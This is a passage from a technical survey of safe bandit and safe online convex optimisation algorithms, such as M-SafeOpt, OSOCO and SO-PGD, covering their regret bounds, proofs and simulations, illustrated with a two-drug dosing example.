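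Let λ₋ be the smallest eigenvalue of E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] for a random seed action x. It is positive if the seed set contains d_g actions with linearly independent features. Suppose also that no kernel value exceeds 1. If T′ is at least (8/λ₋) log(d_g/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ

σ²_{g,t−1}(x_ε) ≤ 2σ² / (2σ² + λ₋T′)

in all later rounds, where σ² is the noise variance. Combining this with the condition on x_ε gives a second minimum length for the first phase, 8σ²β_T²/(λ₋ε²). The theorem sets T′ to the larger of the two lengths. For large enough T, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

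R_T ≤ QT′ + √( C₁ T β_T² γ_T ), with C₁ = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²).

Here Q bounds the difference between any two rewards with high probability, and γ_T is the maximum information gain for the reward's kernel. For a fixed margin, T′ grows only logarithmically with T, so the regret is Õ(√(Tγ_T)).

### The margin and a tight constraint

The theorem does not cover a tight constraint. By definition, x_ε has a safety gap of at least ε, meaning that g(x_ε) exceeds the threshold by at least ε. If the best safe action lies exactly on the threshold, the theorem compares the learner with x_ε instead and leaves out the difference in reward between the two actions. Safe-LUCB reached the √T rate under the same condition, a positive safety gap of known size.

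To estimate the method's regret against the true optimum, suppose that keeping a margin of ε lowers the reward by at most a constant times ε, which is plausible for smooth functions on a fine grid. Over T rounds the margin adds regret of order εT, and the first phase adds regret of order 1/ε². The total is smallest, of order T^(2/3), when ε is about T^(−1/3). This is the same rate as Safe-LUCB's, even though the learner now observes the constraint. On a coarse grid, the best action with a margin may be worse than the true optimum by a fixed amount however small ε is, and the regret could then grow linearly.

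The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), has infinitely many features, so the argument based on the smallest eigenvalue does not apply directly. Amani and colleagues approximate the kernel with D_g features and apply the argument to those. The approximation error must be at most ε²σ²/(32T³β_T²), so a longer run requires more features. With d input variables, the seed set must contain on the order of (d + log(T/ε))^d actions, compared with d for a linear constraint.

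The location of the seed actions matters as well as their number. If they all lie in a small region, two smooth functions can take nearly the same values there and differ widely elsewhere. The features of the seed actions are then nearly dependent, so λ₋ is very small and T′ is very large. The theorem requires λ₋ to be positive but gives no lower bound for it. As T grows, the number of features rises and λ₋ may fall, so whether T′ remains small compared with T depends on the seed set. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, consider the approach to be best suited to models with finitely many features.

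### SGP-UCB against the earlier algorithms

Amani and colleagues compared SGP-UCB with StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt for separate constraints. They drew 100 actions from a disc, generated functions with squared-exponential kernels and averaged regret over 30 problems of 500 rounds each. All the algorithms started from the same seed set. After its theoretical search time, SafeOpt-MC switched to the action with the highest lower bound on reward.

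The results depended on the size of the seed set. With 1 to 10 seed actions, SGP-UCB performed poorly because it could not learn enough about the constraint. With 11 to 20, StageOpt still did well by comparison. With 21 to 25, SGP-UCB had lower regret than both earlier algorithms. A version of SGP-UCB without the first phase had almost linear regret in every case.

Regret in these tests is measured against x_ε, which StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC may be unable to reach from their seed. Part of SGP-UCB's advantage with large seed sets therefore comes from the choice of benchmark. SafeOpt's rule of playing the most uncertain action is also unsuited to keeping regret low, even when reachability is not an issue. For example, with a linear kernel and a known safe set that contains one unit of each drug alone, the rule can cycle through the drugs forever, including those that barely work.

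In the tests, Amani and colleagues stopped the first phase when the safe region had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds, instead of using the exploration length from the theorem. With the stated noise level of 0.1 and a margin of 0.01, the theorem for squared-exponential kernels requires more than 70,000 exploratory rounds, but each run had only 500. They acknowledge that loose constants in the guarantees of all these algorithms make them hard to compare in theory.

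### A safe boundary for every x

Toxicity usually rises with the dose. Losalka and Scarlett model this by writing an action as (s, x), where the safety function never decreases in s. Here s is a variable between 0 and 1, such as the dose of one drug, not the slack. The other variables x may describe a second drug or the patient, and the safety function may depend on them in any smooth way. The learner also knows that s = 0 is safe for every x.

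For each x, the safe values of s then form a single interval that starts at 0. If a dose of 0.4 is safe for some x, every smaller dose is also safe for that x. The learner can approach the upper end of the interval from below without crossing an unsafe gap, so it can reach every safe action, unlike in the stimulator example.

The first algorithm, M-SafeUCB, uses one function f for both reward and toxicity, with the constraint f(s, x) ≤ h. This fits a trial that looks for the maximum tolerated dose and assumes that more of the drug always works better. For each x, M-SafeUCB finds the largest s at which the upper confidence bound on f equals h. It then plays the most uncertain of these boundary actions.

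M-SafeUCB sets an upper limit on the reward, so the boundary of the safe region has the highest permitted reward, whereas in SafeOpt it has the lowest. M-SafeUCB needs no separate expanders because a boundary action both earns a high reward and helps to move the boundary, as the largest certainly safe dose did in the one-drug example.

The regret in a round is h − f(s_t, x_t). The upper bound at the chosen action is h, and the lower bound is 2β_t σ_{t−1}(s_t, x_t) below it, so

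h − f(s_t, x_t) ≤ 2β_t σ_{t−1}(s_t, x_t).

If even s = 0 has an upper bound above h, the learner plays s = 0 and the inequality still holds. Adding up the uncertainties as in the GP-UCB proof gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T = O( B√(Tγ_T) + √( Tγ_T(γ_T + log(1/δ)) ) ),

where B is a known bound on the RKHS norm of f. The bound needs no safety margin and no exploration phase, and it compares the learner with actions exactly on the limit.

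A learner could achieve low regret by choosing one x and slowly raising s. Losalka and Scarlett therefore prove a second result about the whole boundary. M-SafeUCB always plays the most uncertain boundary action, and the average uncertainty of the actions it plays over T rounds is small, so in at least one round the uncertainty was small for every x at once. For every x at which f reaches the safety limit, the value of f on the final estimated boundary is within order β_T√(γ_T/T) of that limit. Unlike SafeOpt's search time, neither bound has a factor for the number of reachable actions.

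One of their simulations gave a drug to patients of different ages, with toxicity

1 / (1 + e^(−5da))

for dose d and rescaled age a between 0 and 2. The limit was 0.9, so the highest safe dose is about 0.44 at a = 1 and 0.22 at a = 2. M-SafeUCB, SafeOpt and an algorithm that simply plays the most uncertain safe action all respected the limit, and they found the safe region about equally well. M-SafeUCB tended to have the lowest regret. SafeOpt performed much worse when it used too small a Lipschitz constant, which M-SafeUCB does not need.

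### When reward and toxicity differ

In many combination therapies, efficacy peaks at a moderate dose and then falls. M-SafeUCB could still map the safe boundary, but it might give many patients doses that work poorly. Losalka and Scarlett (2024) therefore treat the reward f and the safety function g separately. The constraint is g(s, x) ≤ h, and only g has to be monotone in s.

The algorithm, M-SafeOpt, assumes that as s increases, f rises at a rate of at most L and g at a rate of at least m > 0. For each x, let p_t(x) be the largest dose that the data so far prove safe. The minimum growth rate limits how far the safe region can extend beyond p_t(x), and the maximum growth rate limits how much reward the learner could gain there. M-SafeOpt expands the safe region at x only if this optimistic reward exceeds what some other safe action is certain to earn. It discards x if no dose, proven safe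 or not, could exceed that certain reward.

In the two-drug example, s is the dose of B and x is the dose of A. Suppose the doctor is considering adding B to a full dose of A, where no amount of B has yet been proven safe. A full dose of A alone has a toxicity of at least 0.9, and B adds at least 0.5 per full dose. Since the limit is 1, at most 0.2 of a dose of B could be safe. If a full dose of A alone has a reward of at most 1.1 and B adds at most 2 per full dose, no safe combination with a full dose of A has a reward above 1.1 + 2 · 0.2 = 1.5. Once the doctor has found a dose of B alone with a reward that is certainly at least 1.55, there is no reason to test a full dose of A again.

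M-SafeOpt's remaining candidates are the boundary actions worth expanding and, for each remaining x, the safe action with the highest upper bound on reward. It plays the candidate with the widest confidence interval. For boundary actions, it considers the intervals for both reward and toxicity.

### The proof with and without a known safe optimum

The best safe action is (s⋆, x⋆), and W_t is the larger of β_t^f σ_{t−1}^f and β_t^g σ_{t−1}^g at the action the learner plays. The superscripts f and g refer to the reward and toxicity models.

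If the data do not yet prove (s⋆, x⋆) safe, the proven dose p_t(x⋆) is below s⋆. The upper toxicity bound at p_t(x⋆) is at least h, and the true toxicity at s⋆ is at most h. The difference in toxicity between the two doses is therefore at most the width of the confidence interval at p_t(x⋆):

m(s⋆ − p_t(x⋆)) ≤ 2β_t^g σ_{t−1}^g(p_t(x⋆), x⋆).

Multiplying the difference in dose by L bounds the lost reward:

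f(s⋆, x⋆) − f(p_t(x⋆), x⋆) ≤ (2L/m) · β_t^g σ_{t−1}^g(p_t(x⋆), x⋆).

This loss is the regret of safety. As in Safe-LUCB, it is proportional to the learner's uncertainty about safety near the optimum, but M-SafeOpt reduces this uncertainty without an exploration phase. The boundary action at x⋆ is one of its candidates, because expanding there could lead to the optimum. The learner plays a candidate that is at least as uncertain, so the regret of safety is at most (2L/m)W_t and can be large only in rounds whose action is informative.

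The learner may also lose reward by choosing a different x, or by playing a boundary action for information. The rules for discarding x and for expanding limit these losses to multiples of W_t as well. The total loss in the round is at most

(8 + 6L/m) W_t.

If the data already prove that (s⋆, x⋆) is safe, the learner could play it, and the usual optimism argument applies. The highest upper bound among the safe doses at x⋆ is at least f(s⋆, x⋆), and the loss is at most (4 + 2L/m)W_t. The algorithm runs the same way in both cases, without identifying which one holds.

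Adding up the rounds gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T = O( (1 + L/m) · ( β_T^g √(Tγ_T^g) + β_T^f √(Tγ_T^f) ) ).

A tight constraint does not change the rate at which regret grows. In the two-drug example, a full dose of B adds 2 to the reward and 1 to the toxicity, so L/m is 2 if the doctor knows both effects exactly. S-COLTS has the same ratio of lost reward to slack when it starts from the empty dose. In both bounds, safety adds more regret when a small amount of toxicity makes a large difference to the reward.

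The factor L/m multiplies both terms, although only the toxicity term should need it. Losalka and Scarlett remove it from the reward term by weighting uncertainty about toxicity by L/m when the learner compares boundary actions. The regret bound then no longer depends on the units of toxicity. However, the choice of action depends more heavily on L and m, which a user may not know well.

Some limits on how fast toxicity and efficacy grow are necessary. Suppose toxicity levels off just below the limit, at h − 0.001, over a wide range of doses, and then rises above it. Telling h − 0.001 from h + 0.001 takes on the order of a million measurements with noise of standard deviation 1, and a smaller gap would take even more. If efficacy rises over the same range, the learner loses reward throughout this time. If efficacy could instead jump at the highest safe dose, even a tiny error in locating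 that dose could lose a fixed amount of reward. A positive minimum growth rate is a stronger condition than strict monotonicity. For example, s² is strictly increasing for s ≥ 0, but its slope at s = 0 is zero.

In simulations, M-SafeOpt's average regret fell towards zero in a two-drug trial where efficacy peaked at intermediate doses, while SafeOpt-MC and the purely exploratory algorithm kept testing poor combinations. On a pendulum task, SafeOpt-MC did about as well as M-SafeOpt. These tests favoured M-SafeOpt because Losalka and Scarlett calculated its growth rates from the true functions. More cautious rates slowed learning, and overly optimistic rates sped it up in the tests but could make the algorithm discard the best x.

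### How smoothness affects the rate

The bounds depend on γ_T, which differs widely between kernels. For the squared-exponential kernel with d inputs, γ_T is of order (log T)^(d+1), so γ_T√T is still Õ(√T). The Matérn kernels describe rougher functions. They have a smoothness parameter ν, and their information gain is of order

T^(d/(2ν + d)) log T.

A common choice is ν = 5/2, for which a random draw from the process has two derivatives. With one input, the exponent is 1/(5 + 1), and γ_T is about T^(1/6). The usual radius for a fixed function is of order √γ_T, which gives a regret bound of order

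γ_T√T = T^(1/6) · T^(1/2) = T^(2/3).

Safe-LUCB has this rate under a tight constraint, but here the rate holds for ordinary GP-UCB, which has no safety constraint. A 2/3 exponent in a safe Gaussian-process bound is therefore not evidence that safety slows learning.

The exponent rises with the number of inputs. For ν = 5/2, leaving out logarithms, the orders are:

| Inputs | γ_T | γ_T√T | √(γ_T T) |
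|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.17 | T^0.67 | T^0.58 |
| 2 | T^0.29 | T^0.79 | T^0.64 |
| 3 | T^0.38 | T^0.88 | T^0.69 |
| 5 | T^0.50 | T^1.00 | T^0.75 |

The bound γ_T√T is sublinear only if ν > d/2, where d is the number of inputs. A problem with one safety variable s and one other variable x has two inputs. With five inputs, the bound is no longer sublinear. Losalka and Scarlett state their theorem for any valid radius, so it also holds with confidence bounds from 2023 that give sublinear regret without this condition.

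Without safety constraints, algorithms from 2021 and 2022 achieve Õ(√(γ_T T)), the last column of the table, which is close to the best possible for Matérn kernels. For one input and a million rounds, this is about 3,000, compared with 10,000 for γ_T√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Losalka and Scarlett explain that these algorithms are hard to make safe because they choose actions in a few large batches, sometimes only about log log T, and a learner can enlarge the proven safe set only after a batch ends. With so few batches, the learner might never reach the boundary. Losalka and Scarlett left open whether this difficulty comes from safety itself or only from the batch method.

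SGP-UCB also has √(γ_T T) in its second phase, but only because it assumes that the functions are random draws from the process.

### The bound on the function's norm

The guarantees for M-SafeUCB and M-SafeOpt require a valid bound B on the RKHS norm of the safety function. As with the parameter bound S in Safe-LUCB, setting B too low undermines the safety guarantee, and setting it too high slows learning.

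Fiedler and colleagues regard this assumption as a central obstacle to using safe Bayesian optimisation in practice. Measurements alone cannot supply the bound, because a toxicity curve with a narrow spike between two tested doses can fit any finite set of measurements as well as a smooth curve does, yet have a much larger norm. SGP-UCB does not need B, but its user must believe that the toxicity curve is a typical draw from the chosen process.

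Many implementations avoid the issue by setting the radius to a convenient constant. Losalka and Scarlett used 3 in their 2024 simulations and note that theoretical values tend to be overly cautious. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that this practice invalidates the safety guarantees. They give a version of SafeOpt with a valid radius, which still requires B, and an alternative, LoSBO, that does not require B.

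LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose among safe actions. It decides which actions are safe from a Lipschitz constant L and a strict limit E on the size of the noise. With a lower threshold h, a past observation y at x proves x′ safe if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

For example, if h = 0, L = 1 and E = 0.2, an observation of 1 guarantees that every action within distance 0.8 is safe, even if the Gaussian-process model is wrong. In the paper's experiments, LoSBO stayed safe and outperformed existing methods on several classes of functions. A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than an RKHS norm because it is a maximum slope, but the user still has to know it. The guarantee covers safety but gives no regret rate.

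*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumptions about the constraint function. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, adjusts its caution based on safety feedback. In exchange, it allows some unsafe actions, and the user can set their share as low as desired but not to zero. For example, researchers could use it to limit overdoses in a trial to 5% of patients, but not to guarantee every patient a safe dose.

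Safe Bayesian optimisation has also worked on large machines. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints Using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) tuned two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, adjusting up to 16 parameters under more than 200 constraints and limiting how far the settings could move in each step. The experiments are evidence that the approach is practical with many constraints at once. They do not test a regret rate, which would require knowing the best safe setting and comparing runs of very different lengths.

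## Unknown constraints when the objective changes every round, from 2022

In all the problems so far, the expected reward of an action stays the same throughout the run. But a power company faces prices that change every hour while the capacity of its lines stays the same. Online convex optimisation models such problems. In each round, the learner picks an action x_t from a convex set, and an adversary picks a convex loss function f_t, which gives the loss (the negative reward) of every action. The adversary can take the learner's earlier actions into account, and the learner sees f_t only after acting.

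The two-drug example fits this model if patients respond differently. Suppose a laboratory tests both drugs on a sample of each patient's tumour, but the results arrive only after treatment. The doctor then learns how well any combination would have worked for that patient. Toxicity per unit of dose is the same for everyone, but the doctor still gets only one noisy measurement of it per patient, at the dose given.

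Regret now compares the learner with the best fixed safe action in hindsight:

R_T = Σ_{t=1..T} f_t(x_t) − min over safe x of Σ_{t=1..T} f_t(x).

For example, suppose the efficacies of drugs A and B alternate between (3, 0) and (0, 2) from patient to patient. Each drug has a toxicity of 1 at full dose, and the limit on total toxicity is 1. The best fixed choice is a full dose of A, which has an average efficacy of 1.5 per patient. A doctor who always knew which drug would work could average 2.5, but regret is measured against the best fixed choice, so it doesn't include this difference.

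If the safe set is known, online gradient descent achieves O(√T) regret. After each round, the learner takes a step of size η against the gradient of the loss, then moves to the nearest point in the safe set. For any fixed safe action u, convexity gives

f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) ≤ ∇f_t(x_t)ᵀ(x_t − u).

If gradients have length at most G, the step changes the squared distance to u by at most η²G² − 2η∇f_t(x_t)ᵀ(x_t − u). The learner therefore moves closer to u whenever its loss is much larger than u's, which cannot continue for long. If every action has length at most L, summing over the rounds bounds the regret by 2L²/η + ηG²T/2, which equals 2LG√T when η = 2L/(G√T).

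### Safe exploration followed by gradient descent

Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (published at AAAI 2022), gave what they believed to be the first regret bound for this problem when the constraint is unknown and must be satisfied in every round. The learner faces m linear constraints, aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ, and observes a noisy value of each one after every action. It also knows a safe action x₀ and its slack s, which is now the smallest slack over all m constraints.

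Their algorithm, SO-PGD, first explores for T′ rounds with random actions close to x₀:

x_t = (1 − ω)x₀ + ωζ_t, with ω = s/L_A.

Here ζ_t is a random vector of length at most 1, and L_A is an upper bound on the length of the vectors aᵢ. Suppose the doctor's usual treatment is 0.35 of a full dose of each drug, with toxicity 0.7 and slack 0.3. If L_A = 1.5, then ω = 0.2, and the exploratory doses lie within 0.2 of (0.28, 0.28), so their toxicity is at most about 0.84.

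After exploring, SO-PGD computes the pessimistic set P and runs online gradient descent inside it. Unlike Safe-LUCB, it never updates this set, so it does not use later constraint measurements.

The regret has three parts. Let x̂ be the point of P closest to the best safe action x⋆.

- Exploration adds at most 2LG·T′, because any two actions are at most 2L apart.
- Gradient descent adds at most 2LG√T compared with always playing x̂.
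- Playing x̂ instead of x⋆ adds at most G‖x̂ − x⋆‖ per round, which is the regret of safety.

To bound the distance between x̂ and x⋆, Chaudhary and Kalathil lower every limit bᵢ by

τ = 2β_T L/√λ_min,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix after exploration. Actions that satisfy these stricter limits lie in P, because τ covers twice the uncertainty about any action. The distance from a safe action to this smaller set is at most √d·τ/C, where the constant C depends only on the constraints. Exploration makes λ_min at least ½ω²vT′ with high probability, where v is the variance of each entry of ζ_t. The third part is therefore at most

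( √(8d) LGβ_T / (Cω√v) ) · T/√T′.

The exploration cost and this term balance, as in Safe-LUCB, at T′ = T^(2/3). The total regret is Õ(T^(2/3)).

The guarantee applies only if exploration is long enough for the smaller set to be non-empty, which requires

T ≥ ( √8 β_T L / (ω√v s) )³.

In the example, with L = √2, v = ½ and β_T = 2, the required number is about 7 million patients. Halving the slack multiplies this number by 64, because ω is also proportional to s.

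In simulations with a million rounds, regret divided by t^(2/3) levelled off, as the bound predicts. One of the two tests was a weak test of an algorithm for changing objectives. Its linear losses were random positive multiples of the same function, plus a constant, so the same corner of the safe set was best in every round.

Chaudhary and Kalathil left open whether √T regret was possible without stronger assumptions. Safe-LUCB achieves √T regret by assuming a known lower bound on the safety gap, but that assumption makes little sense here because the best action depends on losses that the adversary has yet to choose.

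### Optimistic safety

Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, achieve Õ(d√T) regret with the same constraint feedback and no violations, with high probability. Their algorithm, OSOCO, needs no exploration phase and uses an optimistic estimate of which actions are safe, since the loss functions themselves involve no noise.

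Besides the pessimistic set, OSOCO maintains an optimistic set, which contains the actions whose lowest plausible constraint values are within the limits:

{ x : âᵢᵀx − β_t w_t(x) ≤ bᵢ for every i }.

With high probability, the optimistic set includes every truly safe action. An ordinary online learning algorithm treats every action in this set as safe and picks a proposal x̃_t from it. OSOCO then plays α_t x̃_t, where α_t ≤ 1 is the largest factor that brings the proposal into the pessimistic set. This scaling comes from ROFUL, a 2023 bandit algorithm that S-COLTS also builds on. The known safe action is the origin, so s is the smallest of the limits.

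Scaling makes a separate exploration phase unnecessary because it preserves the direction of the proposal. In the earlier bandit example, the doctor could safely give 0.91 of a full dose of A but only 0.3 of a full dose of the more effective drug B, and so kept giving A. OSOCO's optimistic set still includes a full dose of B, so the online algorithm proposes that dose and the doctor gives 0.3 of it. The reward is 0.31 lower than for 0.91 of A, but the doctor can measure B's toxicity, and the permitted dose of B rises.

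The proof turns this into an inequality. Consider a single constraint with limit b, and suppose OSOCO had to scale the proposal down. The highest plausible toxicity of the action it plays is then exactly b. The lowest plausible toxicity of the proposal was at most b, so that of the scaled action is at most α_t b. The plausible toxicities of the action played therefore span at least (1 − α_t)b. Since they span 2β_t w_t(x_t),

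1 − α_t ≤ 2β_t w_t(x_t)/b.

With several constraints, s replaces b. Scaling adds a loss of at most GL(1 − α_t), which is large only when the learner plays an action whose toxicity is uncertain. The widths of the actions played sum to order √(dT log T), as in the unconstrained bandit proof. SO-PGD's analysis needed a bound on the uncertainty at x⋆, a point the learner might never approach without exploration.

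The remaining regret comes from the proposals. The optimistic set contains x⋆, so the online algorithm competes with x⋆ or something better. Each time the set changes, this algorithm has to start again. OSOCO therefore updates both sets only when the determinant of the Gram matrix has doubled, which happens at most about 4d log T times. If the online algorithm has regret at most K√n over n rounds, the total is at most

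(8LG/s) β_T √(3dT log T) + K√(4dT log T) + 4LG√(2T log(1/δ)).

Learning is harder over the optimistic set than over the true safe set because the optimistic set need not be convex. With one constraint, for example, it is the union of the sets that each plausible parameter would allow. Ordinary gradient descent has no guarantee on such a set. Hedge, which keeps a weight for every point of a fine grid, works with K of order √d up to logarithms, but it is slow in high dimensions. A faster version replaces the optimistic set with a slightly larger union of 2d convex sets, runs gradient descent in each, and uses Hedge to choose among them. This raises the regret bound by a factor of √d, to Õ(d^(3/2)√T). A similar approximation added the same factor to the bound of Amani and colleagues.

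In small simulations with 30 runs, an algorithm that permits violations had the lowest regret but violated the constraints considerably. OSOCO had the next lowest regret, followed by SO-PGD, and OSOCO never violated the fixed constraint.

Strongly convex losses do not obviously improve the rate. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, achieve O(log T) regret for such losses, but their learner may violate the constraints. OSOCO's bound on the regret added by scaling uses only the maximum slope of the losses, so it remains of order √T even when the losses are strongly convex.

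### When safe learning is possible at all

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) does not assume that the constraint is linear. The constraint is g(x) ≤ 0 for an unknown function g from a known class, and the learner starts with a set of safe actions. The method combines two existing algorithms, which the paper calls oracles. A regression oracle predicts the constraint's values from noisy observations, with total squared error at most E. A learning oracle achieves low regret when it is given the set of available actions in each round.

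The method keeps every function in the class that is close enough to the regression oracle's predictions so far. An action is in the optimistic set if it is safe under at least one of these functions, and in the pessimistic set if it is safe under all of them. The learning oracle selects an action from the optimistic set, possibly at random, and a rule M, which is scaling in OSOCO, converts it into an action from the pessimistic set.

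Sridharan and Yoo ask whether the conversion provides enough information for what it costs. Let D_t be the greatest disagreement between the remaining functions at the action played, and let q be a price per unit of disagreement. Their complexity measure is

V_t(q) = (largest possible increase in expected loss from the conversion) − q · (expected value of D_t).

If V_t(q) is never positive, the information gained at price q pays for all the reward lost through caution. The regret is at most

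Σ V_t(q) + q · min over ε of { εT + 20·E·dim(ε)/ε } + (regret of the learning oracle) + √(2T log(1/δ)).

The eluder dimension, dim(ε), replaces the determinant argument used for linear models. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the constraint's values at earlier actions never determine its value at the next action to within about ε. For linear functions in d dimensions, it is of order d log(1/ε).

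Regret can be linear even with good oracles and a small eluder dimension. Suppose the constraint is aᵀx ≤ 0, the vector a may point in any direction, and the learner knows only that the origin is safe. Playing the origin gives no information about a, so the pessimistic set never grows. If the constraint is instead aᵀx ≤ b with b > 0, and a has length at most 1, all actions of length at most b are safe from the start, and the learner can use them to measure a in every direction.

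Sridharan and Yoo show that their measure captures this obstacle in the long run. Suppose the loss stays fixed, unsafe actions are no better than the best safe one, and the eluder dimension is finite at every scale. If the average of V_t(q) stays above zero for some price q, whatever the rule M, no algorithm that is safe in every round can have sublinear regret. The proof identifies a set of safe actions that the learner can never safely leave, even though it can learn their constraint values to any accuracy. Every action outside the set is unsafe under some function that agrees with g on the set, and every action inside is worse than the best safe action by a fixed amount. In the SafeOpt example, the stimulator was confined to settings between 0 and 4 in the same way. This result distinguishes problems where learning is possible from those where it is not, but it does not give the best exponent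 when learning is possible.

For linear constraints, the inequality behind OSOCO settles the matter. Scaling costs at most GL(1 − α_t), and the disagreement at the action played is at least (1 − α_t)b, so a price of q = GL/b is enough. With E of order d log T, setting ε to about d log T/√T gives

O( (d/b) √T log(T/(dδ)) )

for linear losses, at a fixed slope and maximum length. With m constraints, the bound grows by a factor of m, whereas OSOCO's depends on m only through a logarithm.

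The theory also covers finite lists of actions. Suppose any two possible toxicity curves differ by at least Δ₀ at some dose known to be safe. The learner can then play the safe dose at which the remaining curves differ most until only one curve is left, and q = 1/Δ₀ is enough. This resembles SGP-UCB's assumption that the constraint can be learned everywhere from the seed set. For general classes, Sridharan and Yoo prove only that a suitable learning oracle exists, but they give a concrete algorithm for linear losses with linear constraints.

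The learner needs the rule M only because the constraint must hold in every round. If it could play the optimistic proposals directly, its total violation would be at most the minimum over ε in the bound above, with no condition on the initial safe set.

### What the learner observes

SO-PGD uses only the gradient of the loss at the action it plays, while OSOCO and the method of Sridharan and Yoo use the whole loss function. For linear losses, one gradient describes the whole function up to a constant, so the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T does not depend on richer loss feedback. All three methods receive only noisy values of the constraint at the actions played.

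Two papers from 2025 replace the noisy measurements with exact ones. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025) covers a fixed convex constraint g(x) ≤ 0 that need not be linear. The learner sees the constraint's exact value and a subgradient (a slope) at each action played. After an ordinary gradient step, the algorithm uses this slope to predict the constraint's value at the new point. If the prediction is above a slightly tightened limit, the algorithm moves the point just far enough to bring the prediction down to that limit. The regret is O(√T) and every action is safe, provided that the learner starts with a known action that satisfies the constraint with a margin and that the constraint is not too flat near the edge of the safe set. Earlier algorithms with the same constraint feedback had regret bounds ranging from T^(3/4)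 down to √T, but satisfied the constraint only in total over the run.

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, let the constraint change by at most δ per round and reveal the whole constraint function after each round. Their simplest algorithm finds the best action for the previous round's loss and constraint, with the limit tightened by δ. The next constraint differs by at most δ, so the action is still safe. The benchmark is the best safe action of each separate round, which is stricter than a fixed action. For strongly convex losses, the regret is

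O( √((V_f + V_g)T) ),

where V_f and V_g = δT bound the total change in the losses and in the constraint. If the losses change no faster than the constraint, this is √T for δ = 1/T and T^(3/4) for δ = 1/√T. If δ stays constant, the bound is linear.

| Work | Loss information used | Constraint information | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Kalathil | gradient at the action played | noisy value at the action played | Õ(T^(2/3)) |
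| Hutchinson and colleagues (OSOCO) | whole function | noisy value at the action played | Õ(d√T) |
| Sridharan and Yoo, linear case | whole function | noisy value at the action played | Õ(d√T/b) |
| Hutchinson and Alizadeh | gradient at the action played | exact value and slope at the action played | O(√T) |
| Hamoud and colleagues | whole function | whole function, after the round | O(√((V_f + V_g)T)), against each round's best action |

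Learning is much harder when the constraint is both noisy and free to change. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) constructs two problems that no learner can tell apart, because their data look the same. To illustrate with a drug, suppose a higher dose is always better. In one problem, every dose up to 0.5 is safe, and each toxicity measurement is wrong by +θ or −θ at random. In the other, the measurements are exact, but the highest safe dose switches at random between 0.5 − θ and 0.5 + θ from patient to patient.

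A doctor who must be safe in the second problem can never give more than 0.5 − θ. Keeping to that limit in the first problem loses at least θ per patient, so the regret is linear. Aggarwal proves that even if some violations are allowed, either the expected regret in the first problem or the expected sum of violations in the second is at least θT/3, for θ up to ½.

A version of OSOCO handles constraints drawn independently at random in each round, with Õ(√T) expected regret. It avoids this lower bound by requiring safety only on average over the draws. A dose of 0.5 meets that requirement in both problems, although in the second it is too high for half of the patients.

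## How the shape of the feasible set affects regret, from 2023

Some safety limits involve several effects at once. For example, a combination of drugs may lower both blood pressure and heart rate, and a patient may tolerate a large drop in one only if the drop in the other is small. The tolerable pairs of changes form a region, and the best safe treatment may lie at one of its corners. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, studied how the shape of such a region affects regret.

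In their problem, the learner plays an action x_t and observes a noisy response with n entries,

y_t = Θx_t + ε_t,

where the matrix Θ is unknown. The true response Θx_t must lie in a known set E in every round. The doctor thus knows which changes a patient can tolerate, but not how the doses cause them. The reward is f(Θx_t) for a known function f, which changes by at most M per unit of distance between responses. Neither f nor E has to be convex. One motivation is the power grid, where the limits on power flows are generally non-convex.

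The two-drug problem is a special case. The response consists of efficacy and toxicity, f returns the efficacy, and E contains the responses with toxicity at most 1, within wide limits that keep E bounded.

The learner knows that each row of Θ has length at most S. The algorithm adapts Safe-LUCB. It first plays T′ random safe actions, then chooses optimistically within the pessimistic set, which here contains the actions whose plausible responses all lie in E. The plausible responses to an action form a small region around the estimated response, which does not fit far into a sharp corner of E.

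### Measuring how sharp a set is

Take a set D and a radius r, the shrinkage. The shrunk version D_r contains every point of D around which a ball of radius r fits inside D. The maximum shrinkage H is the radius of the largest ball that fits anywhere in D. For r up to H, the sharpness of D is the greatest distance from a point of D to the nearest point of D_r:

Sharp_D(r) = max over y in D of ( min over y′ in D_r of ‖y − y′‖ ).

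If the learner knows every response to within r, the sharpness limits how far it must stay from the best safe response.

A disc of radius R shrinks to a disc of radius R − r, so its sharpness is r. A square loses a strip of width r along each side, which moves its corners inwards by √2·r. In general, a corner of angle α moves by

r / sin(α/2),

because the new corner must be at distance r from both sides. This is 2r at 60° and about 11.5r at 10°. If the doctor is uncertain of a response by 0.01, a cautious treatment can come within 0.01 of the edge of a disc, but only within about 0.115 of the tip of a 10° corner.

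A polytope is a bounded set with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube. In m dimensions, one can write it as { y : Ny ≤ h }, with one row of the matrix N for each side. Hutchinson and colleagues show that

Sharp_D(r) ≤ √m · K · r,

where K is the largest condition number of any m linearly independent rows of N. The condition number of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector divided by the smallest. It is large when sides are nearly parallel and so meet in a narrow corner.

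The proof looks only at corners, since the distance to a convex set such as D_r is greatest at a corner of the polytope. Suppose that the rows of N have length 1, so that shrinking moves every side inwards by r. If N′ contains the m rows for the sides that meet at a corner, the shifted sides meet at a distance of

r · ‖(N′)⁻¹(1, …, 1)‖

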